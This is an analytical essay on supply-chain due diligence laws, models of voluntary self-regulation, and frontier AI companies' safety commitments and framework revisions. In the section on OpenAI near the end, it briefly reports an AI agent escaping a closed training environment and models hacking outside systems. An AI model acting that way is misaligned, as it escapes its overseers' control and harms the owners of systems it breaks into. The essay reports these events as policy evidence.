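Evidence of gains for workers comes mainly from Germany. Schufft (2026) collected cases for the NGOs Germanwatch and Misereor in *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz*, using 21 interviews with people from unions, companies, associations and NGOs.

In one case, a haulage firm owed a lorry driver four months' wages and refused to pay even after the German trade union federation intervened. It paid soon after the driver complained to its customers, which were subject to the German act. In Turkey, a German retailer had gone to court to block official recognition of a union, but it agreed to negotiate after the union and its international allies threatened legal steps under the act. The resulting agreement raised pay considerably for almost 1,000 employees.

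Banana workers in Ecuador and Costa Rica had more mixed results. Their unions complained to four German supermarket chains about low wages and about planes spraying pesticides over people in the fields. One supplier paid workers the wages it owed, and another stopped using labour brokers. But two of the chains still refused to work out effective measures with the people affected.

The act seems to have worked in these cases by giving a powerful company a reason to use influence it already had. The lorry driver's employer found it harder to ignore its customers than to ignore him. Tarn, the invented shirt company, might also have enough influence over a sewing factory to get workers their overtime pay, but never use it until a law gave it a reason to address the factory's conduct.

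These cases do not show how often the act works, because Schufft chose them as examples and both publishers support the act. The workers also had unions or advisers who knew about the act. Members of parliament pointed out in a question published by the Deutscher Bundestag that companies need not disclose their suppliers, and that the regulator publishes no list of the companies covered. Workers may therefore not know that a German company buys the goods they produce, or that they can complain to anyone.

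### Inspections, complaints and fines

The German regulator, BAFA, can investigate on its own initiative or in response to a complaint. The German government gave figures for both in July 2026, in its answer to a question from the Greens (Deutscher Bundestag, *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, 2026). The 2024 figures below come from the Greens' introduction, which cites BAFA's annual report.

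| BAFA's work | Number |
|---|---|
| Checks on its own initiative, 2024 | 851 |
| Complaints received, 2024 | 290 |
| Routine risk-based checks it expected to make in 2025 | About 1,100 |
| Routine risk-based checks it opened in 2025 | 308 |
| Checks it opened after tip-offs, January to May 2026 | 13 |
| Fine proceedings it completed, January to September 2025 | 11 |
| Fine proceedings it completed, October 2025 to May 2026 | 3 |

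A completed fine proceeding can end without a fine, and the government did not say how many companies had paid one.

BAFA also finished 164 routine checks between January and May 2026. It found violations in 14 (9%) and gave the company advice in 103. The checks focused on whether companies had a regular risk analysis and a policy statement, so the low violation rate is weak evidence of conditions in the factories that supply them.

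People who asked BAFA to act saw few results. It received 137 such requests between January and 25 June 2026 and opened 85 examinations, but completed only three. It closed one with advice to the company, rejected another as unfounded, and dropped the third. In *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, the aid agency Brot für die Welt had similarly found hardly any effective remedy in the act's first two years.

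One of the earliest complaints was a partial success. In April 2023 a Bangladeshi garment workers' union and two NGOs complained that IKEA and Amazon should have signed the Bangladesh Accord, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implementation of the German Supply Chain Act*. Schufft, apparently describing the same dispute without naming the companies, reports that some workers were paid more reliably and worked less overtime. But neither the companies nor BAFA involved the union in what followed, and the improvements remained isolated.

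### Do the laws reward procedure?

The legal scholar Surya Deva had warned that companies might comply without changing much for the people at risk, whom lawyers call rightsholders. Deva (2023) argues in *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe* that a law can require a process without requiring its intended outcome. The company, or a consultant it pays, runs the process and should consult rightsholders, but they have no power to stop it.

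Deva's example is a planned steel plant in Odisha, India. Thousands of farmers opposed giving up their land for it. The company held a public consultation and offered jobs and other ways to earn a living, and the project went ahead despite the farmers' opposition. Deva also fears that companies could use due diligence as a defence in court, so that a law meant to help victims would protect the companies they were suing.

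He proposes six conditions for an effective law. It should:

1. cover human rights, labour, the environment and the climate together;
2. apply to as many businesses as is feasible;
3. reduce the imbalance of power between companies and the people affected;
4. require results in some situations, as well as a process;
5. draw "red lines" around activities that no amount of due diligence makes acceptable;
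6. provide effective remedies.

Deva tested the French, Dutch, Swiss, Norwegian and German laws against these conditions and called them "half-hearted attempts". The fourth and fifth conditions would change the most for a company like Tarn. If Tarn's own managers punished staff for joining a union, Deva would hold Tarn responsible for the result, however good its procedures were. He would accept a duty of care for harm caused by its suppliers. But he doubts that companies can investigate independently in places such as Xinjiang, the Chinese region where Uyghurs face serious abuses. If Tarn bought cotton there, a red line might require it to stop.

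Deva still thinks that binding laws are better than voluntary standards. They should bring in companies that would otherwise do nothing and give victims new ways to seek a remedy. Defenders of the early laws can add that companies have to look for harm before they can prevent it, and that a court can judge a company's plan only once the company has one. On this view, the first laws build the staff, records and case law that stricter laws will need.

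The French experience supports this reply up to a point. Plans became more detailed as NGOs criticised them, and small organisations abroad began writing to French parent companies and citing the act. The Yves Rocher judgment later awarded damages for a gap in a plan. In Germany, unions used a procedural duty to win wages and recognition, so rightsholders were less passive than Deva suggests. But the reply also depends on parliaments using what they learn to strengthen the laws, and in 2026 the EU weakened its law instead.

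### What a causal study would need

Schufft cites a review by the German Institute for Human Rights that found a lack of scientific studies on the German act's effects. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can identify any disasters the law prevented, such as a factory collapse.

Researchers could still compare similar companies. Under the German act's 1,000-employee threshold, a company with 1,050 employees in Germany has duties that one with 950 does not. If wages and safety improved faster at the suppliers of companies just above the threshold than at the suppliers of those just below it, the act would be a likely cause, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

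Such a study would need data on working conditions at thousands of suppliers whose names companies can keep secret. Many suppliers also sell to both groups, so a factory-wide improvement would appear in both and hide the act's effect. The period available for study is also short, because enforcement had weakened less than two years after the threshold fell to 1,000.

### How the EU cut its directive

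In November 2024, only five months after the EU signed the CSDDD, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen first mentioned an "omnibus", a single law that amends several others. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to cut back both the CSDDD and the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which tells large companies what to disclose. A separate "stop-the-clock" directive postponed some deadlines while negotiations continued.

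The Commission's proposal did not change the CSDDD's size thresholds. It removed EU-wide civil liability and would have limited most detailed checks to direct suppliers. Member states then raised the thresholds in their June 2025 position. In the European Parliament, the conservative European People's Party passed the cuts with votes from right-wing and far-right groups, as ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reports. In December, Parliament approved the text it had negotiated with governments. The Council of the EU, where governments vote, adopted it on 24 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026). It entered into force on 18 March.

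The table compares the CSDDD before and after Omnibus I. The thresholds come from Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026), the penalties from JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, and the new dates from DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The count of companies for 2026 comes from Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues' *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (2026), a legal guide by the NGOs ClientEarth and Frank Bold.

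| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Companies covered | About 6,900, by the Commission's estimate | 2,907 |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | National law decides |
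| Climate transition plan | Companies must adopt one and carry it out | No duty |
| Fines | Countries must allow fines of at least 5% of worldwide turnover | Fines cannot exceed 3% |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages, from July 2027 to July 2029 | From 26 July 2029 |

The two counts of companies used different methods, so the difference between them is only approximate. The new thresholds match the first stage of the 2024 timetable, which would have covered companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover from 2027. In effect, the EU kept that first group, gave it two more years to comply and exempted the others.

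The change to fines is bigger than a drop from 5% to 3%, because the old figure was the lowest maximum fine governments could set and the new one is the highest.

Without an EU-wide liability rule, the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on the company's home country. Workers in Turkey could rely on the French act against Yves Rocher, but workers suing a company from another country may have to rely on that country's ordinary negligence rules or on the law of the place where the harm occurred.

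### The case for the cuts

Supporters of Omnibus I wanted to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive, according to CDX's *EU Council Adopts Final Omnibus I Package*. They also objected that a large company might have to provide slightly different information about the same supplier under the CSDDD, the CSRD, a national due diligence law and separate product rules.

Smaller companies could bear these costs even if the directive did not apply to them. Suppose Tarn has 800 employees and sells shirts to ten department stores. The 2024 directive would not have applied to Tarn, but each store might have sent it a different questionnaire about its forty factories. The 2026 text limits such requests to information that is reasonably necessary, as Reed Smith's *EU approves Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D* explains. The text also replaces detailed mapping of the whole supply chain with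 a closer look at the areas where harm is most likely or most severe.

That argument is a much weaker reason for the other cuts. Tarn would have just as many forms to fill in if its customers dropped their climate plans, or if victims lost the EU-wide right to sue those customers.

The competitiveness argument is stronger for companies that sell mainly outside Europe. The 2024 directive applied to foreign companies with large European sales, and the amended version still does, with no minimum number of employees for them. But a European manufacturer competing in Brazil or Indonesia could face a rival with no such duties.

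### Who influenced the cuts?

Critics argue that the Commission listened mainly to large companies. The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU analysed official records of lobby meetings and obtained the participant list for a private roundtable on 6 February 2025, a process that took 17 months. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) report in *By invitation only* that the Commission held this roundtable instead of a public consultation. At least two thirds of the 110 organisations on the list represented business, and 13 described themselves as NGOs. The organisations came from only 12 of the 27 member states. Twelve of the organisations were missing from the EU's register of lobbyists, and the list identified one participant only as a "grocery retail company".

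Small businesses had little access, although helping them was a main justification for the changes. They and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of the published meetings held by the commissioner in charge (Valdis Dombrovskis), his staff, and Parliament's lead negotiator (Jörgen Warborn). In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the proposal.

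ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable. Kergueno and colleagues report that it later claimed the CSDDD had been "modified because of our advocacy". The company had an obvious interest in removing the climate plans, but companies also have reasons to tell their shareholders that their lobbying worked. Meeting records show who had access to decision-makers, but not whether those decision-makers would have decided differently without the meetings.

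The US government also applied pressure. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU promised to ensure that the two directives would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The statement specifically mentioned civil liability and climate duties. Six months earlier, the Commission had already proposed removing EU-wide liability, so that idea did not come from the summer's trade talks. The talks may have had more influence on the climate plans, which the Commission had at first proposed to weaken but keep.

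European politics may explain the outcome as much as lobbying does. Germany's Christian Democrats had pushed for a much weaker directive, as van Rinsum (2026) reports in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, and by the final vote they led the German government. The lobbyists were often asking for what powerful politicians already wanted.

### Germany keeps its act but stops most enforcement

The German act is still in force. The Christian Democrats wanted to abolish it, but their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, disagreed. In April 2025 the coalition agreed to replace it with a law based on the EU directive. Until the new law took effect, the government would punish only serious human rights violations.

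The cabinet approved a bill to this effect on 3 September 2025. The bill's title, as given in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), refers to "relief for companies". Parliament held a first reading in January 2026 but had not voted by late August.

On 26 September 2025, before the vote, the economy ministry instructed BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to fine companies only over serious allegations. BAFA's *Reporting obligation* confirms that the agency stopped these reviews because of the planned change in the law.

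BAFA has also lost most of the staff who worked on the act. Its supply chain department has 101 posts, but only 40 people were working on supply chains when the government answered the Greens in July 2026. BAFA had temporarily moved 43 others, including 19 to a subsidy scheme for electric cars. The government said BAFA had made these decisions itself and was fully performing its legal duties. ZDFheute obtained an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the transfers. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law, told the broadcaster that staffing becomes a problem for the rule of law if it prevents the state from enforcing a statute.

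Experts told Schufft that the long debate over weakening the laws had already led some companies to cut due diligence jobs and suspend measures in their supply chains. A binding law can therefore lose some of its effect before parliament amends it. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, Germany has kept the obligation but weakened the delegation, because the agency that enforces the act now uses its enforcement power much less.

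In July 2026 the coalition agreed to copy the EU directive into German law without adding to it. According to van Rinsum, the new law would cover about 150 companies, compared with about 5,200 under the current act. The directive contains a clause meant to stop governments from using it to weaken existing protections, and campaigners have commissioned a legal opinion on how that clause applies to Germany.

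Switzerland is also following the EU's new limits. Campaigners there have launched another popular initiative on corporate responsibility, and on 25 November 2026 the government sent parliament a counter-proposal. In *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026), the government says the proposal's due diligence duties go no further than the EU's. The duties would cover 30 to 60 companies.

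### What survived, and why

The amended directive still requires the largest companies to look for harm throughout their supply chains, including at indirect suppliers. In this respect it is stronger than the German act, which focuses on direct suppliers. Each country must still have an authority that can investigate and fine companies, and people can take well-founded concerns to it. The directive also still covers large non-EU companies.

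Coverage of the whole supply chain may have survived partly because even businesses disliked the alternative. A rule limited to direct suppliers would have encouraged companies to send forms to all of them, even those with little risk, while ignoring a dangerous mine further up the chain. A risk-based rule lets a company spend less on low-risk suppliers and more on the mine. This approach is also closer to the Guiding Principles, which many large companies had used for years.

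Existing national laws probably also protected the directive. French companies were already bound by a national law and wanted their European rivals covered too. In Germany, the Social Democrats had agreed to end the national act on condition that the EU directive replaced it, so scrapping both would have broken that agreement.

National parliaments can still restore some of what the EU removed. Van den Berghe and colleagues recommend that parliaments cover more companies than the directive requires. In November 2026, Germany's justice ministry was still working on its civil liability rules. That month, Otten (2026), in *JETZT*, urged supporters of the environmental group Robin Wood to write to the minister.

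## Do voluntary commitments prepare the way for law or delay it?

In 1976 the OECD adopted guidelines for multinational companies, partly to counter the binding code that many governments wanted from the United Nations. According to *The Impact of the UN Guiding Principles on Business Attitudes*, business representatives then used the OECD text as the benchmark in the UN talks, where their main aim was to prevent binding rules. Four decades later, French deputies drew on a revised version of the guidelines to write the vigilance act.

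Researchers disagree about whether voluntary commitments are typically a step toward binding law or a way to forestall it by reducing demand for it.

### Commitments as a stage on the way to law

In February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford applied the optimistic theory to AI in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Individual companies first write internal policies. Governments then turn these into joint promises, such as the Seoul commitments, and companies learn which practices work. If too few companies follow the resulting best practice, or if it proves inadequate, lawmakers can make it binding and add to it. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through industry associations before federal regulators built on them.

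Voluntary commitments could make legislation easier in three ways. They give lawmakers a text that companies have already accepted. They lower the cost of complying with a later law, because companies have already hired staff and tried out procedures. And they give companies that have taken on these costs a reason to want their rivals to bear them too.

The supply-chain laws best support the point about a shared text, since campaigners, deputies and judges all used the Guiding Principles. The evidence on costs is weaker, because at most 17% of large German companies met the voluntary standard in 2020, so most companies the law covered probably still had much of the work to do. Some companies asked for laws while the standard was voluntary, but French business as a whole began to favour a European law only after a French statute applied to it.

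Wildeford also has doubts about the theory. Companies can withdraw a promise whenever they like, as Google did in 2025 with its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI changes within a few years. Lawmakers often learn from disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. But an AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a useful beginning but will probably have to become binding.

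### How companies can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can forestall a law by regulating themselves. Citizens who want a law have to find one another, raise money and lobby, so they organise only if they expect the law to be worth the money and effort. Companies can act first and improve their conduct just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

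Suppose several chemical plants pollute a river, and the town downstream values each tonne of waste removed at €1 million. A law would make the plants cut 60 tonnes. A campaign for it would cost the town €20 million and have a 50% chance of success. If the companies do nothing, the town can expect to gain 0.5 × €60 million = €30 million from campaigning, which is more than the cost, so it campaigns.

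If the companies first cut *v* tonnes voluntarily, the law would add only 60 − *v*. The campaign is no longer worth its cost when

0.5 × (60 − *v*) ≤ 20,

or when *v* is at least 20. Suppose each tonne costs the companies €0.5 million to remove. A voluntary cut of 20 tonnes costs them €10 million, while a 50% chance of a law requiring 60 tonnes costs them €15 million on average. They therefore volunteer 20 tonnes and no more.

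The town is also better off. It gets a guaranteed benefit of €20 million. Campaigning would have cost it €20 million for an expected benefit of €30 million, a net gain of only €10 million. The companies thus deter the town from campaigning by improving its situation, whereas an established company in standard economic models deters a competitor by making entry less rewarding.

The result changes with the cost of campaigning.

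| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut that would prevent it | Companies' cheapest choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 40 tonnes, costing €20 million | Risk the law, at an expected €15 million | A 50% chance of a 60-tonne cut |
| €20 million | 20 tonnes, costing €10 million | Volunteer | A certain 20-tonne cut and no law |
| €35 million | None | Do nothing | No cut |

So companies in this example forestall the law only when campaigning is neither very cheap nor very expensive. If it is very expensive, companies have no reason to offer anything.

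The public can lose if companies do less than they claim. If the companies cut only 5 tonnes but convince the town that they have cut 20, the town gets €5 million instead of the €10 million it could expect from campaigning. The public can also lose if the companies drop their promise once the campaigners have disbanded.

Other people may lose even if the companies keep their word. Suppose villages further downstream have no say over the law and value each tonne removed at another €2 million. They would gain an expected €60 million from the town's campaign but only €40 million from the voluntary cut, and this €20 million loss is larger than the town's gain (€10 million) and the companies' saving (€5 million) combined. Workers at the foreign suppliers of Tarn, the invented shirt company, are in a similar position because they cannot vote in Europe, and European campaigners decide whether a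 law is worth fighting for.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked at actual releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when the threat grew. This fits the model, although companies in places with many conservationists may also face other kinds of pressure. The finding also does not show that the reductions prevented any laws.

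A later model by Egorov and Harstad, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, adds boycotts and follows events over time. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Such delays matter more when the harm is severe or hard to reverse.

### Do voluntary programmes change what people want?

Forestalling works only if voluntary action makes people less interested in a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that researchers had mostly ignored the possibility that private rules could change voters' preferences. One exception it mentions is a study of six environmental issues by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

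Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. They reached the activists with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

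The results for activists and officials are the most worrying, because these people start campaigns and write rules. But the experiments measured what people wanted, and whether a law passes depends on much else. In a real dispute, opponents would also tell the same people that the programme was inadequate.

The finding about full participation gives an industry a reason to sign up every company, including those that intend to do very little. The easiest way to get them all to join is to set low standards and carry out no inspections.

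### Responsible Care and the free-rider problem

The river example treated the companies as one, but each would prefer the others to pay. Suppose four equal companies share the 20-tonne cut. A company that dropped out would save €2.5 million, but the campaign would then go ahead. The company's share of the expected cost of the law would be €3.75 million, so it does better to take part. With a hundred companies, each would cut only 0.2 tonnes, and the town would hardly notice if one dropped out.

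The American chemical industry faced this problem after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered from the reputation of the others.

In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it let companies set their own targets. Its pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a small reduction, such as using less office paper, might have satisfied it. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no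 iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members across about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants reported to the US government, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

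Companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than their competitors. In two of the four statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The other two models compared each company or plant with its own earlier record and found no significant difference, but they were a weak test because they relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, joining protected companies from pressure, as the forestalling theory would predict.

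But companies may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and hoped to learn from others. If so, a simple comparison would make even a useful programme look bad. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might therefore lead its owner to join, which would also enrol the owner's plant in Louisiana for reasons unrelated to pollution there. The paper uses enrolments like this to isolate the programme's effect.

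They found no reduction in pollution relative to the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, which would cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The method assumes that a company's plants do not pass cleaner technology to one another, which may not always be true. Still, two studies using different methods found no benefit.

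The nuclear industry's programme seems to have worked better. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they faced less competition. It could also turn to the federal regulator. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a plant, which in one case led to an inspection and a shutdown order.

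### Can companies enforce pledges on each other?

Sanctions can exist without a statute. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers who can work safely or unsafely. Working safely costs more and is slower. The winner takes a large prize but loses everything if its shortcuts cause a disaster.

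When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the model gives three outcomes:

- If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, developers choose safety without any rules.
- If it is between about 33% and 78%, they would do better collectively by working safely, but each is tempted to take shortcuts.
- If it is below about 33%, they do better by taking the risk, and punishing all unsafe work makes them worse off.

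Han and colleagues modelled pairs of developers who could choose to make a mutual safety pledge and were punished only if they broke it. This produced more safe behaviour at intermediate levels of risk than punishment without pledges did, and it left developers free to take shortcuts when the risk was low. So voluntary pledges can work in theory if somebody detects and punishes breaches, which Responsible Care did not do.

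However, the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, a 30% risk could be unacceptable even though every developer in the race wanted to take it. Like the villages downstream, the public would bear losses that the people making the agreement do not count.

### What decides which way a commitment leads?

Both theories require a credible threat of law, since without one companies have little reason to volunteer and lawmakers are not about to act. Whether the threat remains after companies make their promises matters more. In the river example, the campaigners go home and would have to pay another €20 million to start again. Germany avoided this problem by setting a date in advance to review its voluntary target. A similar review would make the river campaigners' next campaign cheaper.

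The review also needs reliable measurements. Responsible Care collected self-assessments signed by chief executives. King and Lenox could test the programme only because the government had required plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A binding duty to disclose can therefore provide the data needed to check whether a voluntary promise is working.

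Evidence of failure does not always lead to a statute. Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002, when it tightened its rules. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says a federal government report credited his research with Lenox as having played a direct role in improving the programme.

Costs also affect whether companies want a law. A company that pays for precautions its rivals skip has a reason to want one, but it can also lower its standards or make its promises depend on what its rivals do, as Anthropic has done with some of its commitments. Responsible Care probably gave its members little reason to ask for a law, since they could join without spending much.

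Even companies that want the law to bind their rivals may want it to be limited. *The Impact of the UN Guiding Principles on Business Attitudes* cites a survey in which companies also expected mandatory due diligence to give them more leverage in their global operations. But according to the article, business is likely to keep resisting liability to victims. Some businesses have asked for a "safe harbour" from lawsuits for companies that prove they carried out due diligence properly.

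## What have frontier AI developers promised, and have they kept their word?

Frontier AI developers made their first joint promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on these promises and scores all sixteen companies.

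### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, and let outsiders do so too, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
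7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any that any company had already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

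The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company got a point for each indicator it had met, judged only by its own public documents up to the end of 2024 and not by leaks or press reports.

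For example, scoring the commitment on risks to society took a lot of interpretation, because the companies had promised "empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what that meant. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but these were also large developers with more to report.

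Protection of model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure is possible. The other five companies could have met at most two indicators each, so the average could not exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

Companies also averaged only 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information about risks with a government, but every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default.

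A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company also has good reasons to keep the details of how it protects its model weights secret. Secrecy is harder to justify for a reward scheme, which works only if outsiders know about it.

Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The wording also caused disagreement. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

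The White House had not set up any monitoring of the commitments. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and suggest that each company publish a progress report after six months.

### The Seoul promise

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. They repeated the eight White House themes as "current best practices" and added that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, in France. Nine of the companies had also signed at the White House. The others included Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

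The central commitment applies when a company's safeguards cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds. In that case, as the text in AGORA puts it, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company decides almost everything on which this depends:

- It sets the level of risk that it considers intolerable, with input from its government "as appropriate".
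- It chooses the safeguards and judges whether they are enough.
- It may withhold details from the public if they would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, although it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its government.
- It must explain how outsiders help to assess its risks and its compliance, "if at all".

The text also lets each company change its approach if it publishes its reasons. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. A company could arguably weaken even that promise without breaking the agreement, if it explained why.

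### Who published a framework, and who followed one?

Ten months after the February 2025 summit in France, METR counted twelve published frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen Seoul signatories were missing from its list.

It is much harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Some of the most specific evidence comes from Anthropic, which reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) records in its public history of the policy that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for.

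Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable for a delay of three days. The incomplete tests are harder for outsiders to assess, because if a test misses an ability, its results won't show that. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it then rewrote the rule it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

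The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

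### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were.

The company described only the lower levels in detail and planned to fill in the rest later. In May 2025 it applied the safeguards of the third level, which deals mainly with help for people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard. The standard already did not require protection against theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

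Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the original had achieved some of its aims. According to the company, the policy had led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It added that lawmakers had since begun to require such documents.

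One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

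Anthropic had also expected clear evidence of danger to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence was unclear and persuaded few people, and Anthropic found that politicians had become more interested in growth and competition.

The last reason was that no company could provide the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which called protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the upper levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

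### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its advice to the industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals, and grades its own progress on them. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which Anthropic replaced with more detailed goals for those projects.

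Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must describe any gap between the company's actual safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require such a review.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and another version followed in July.

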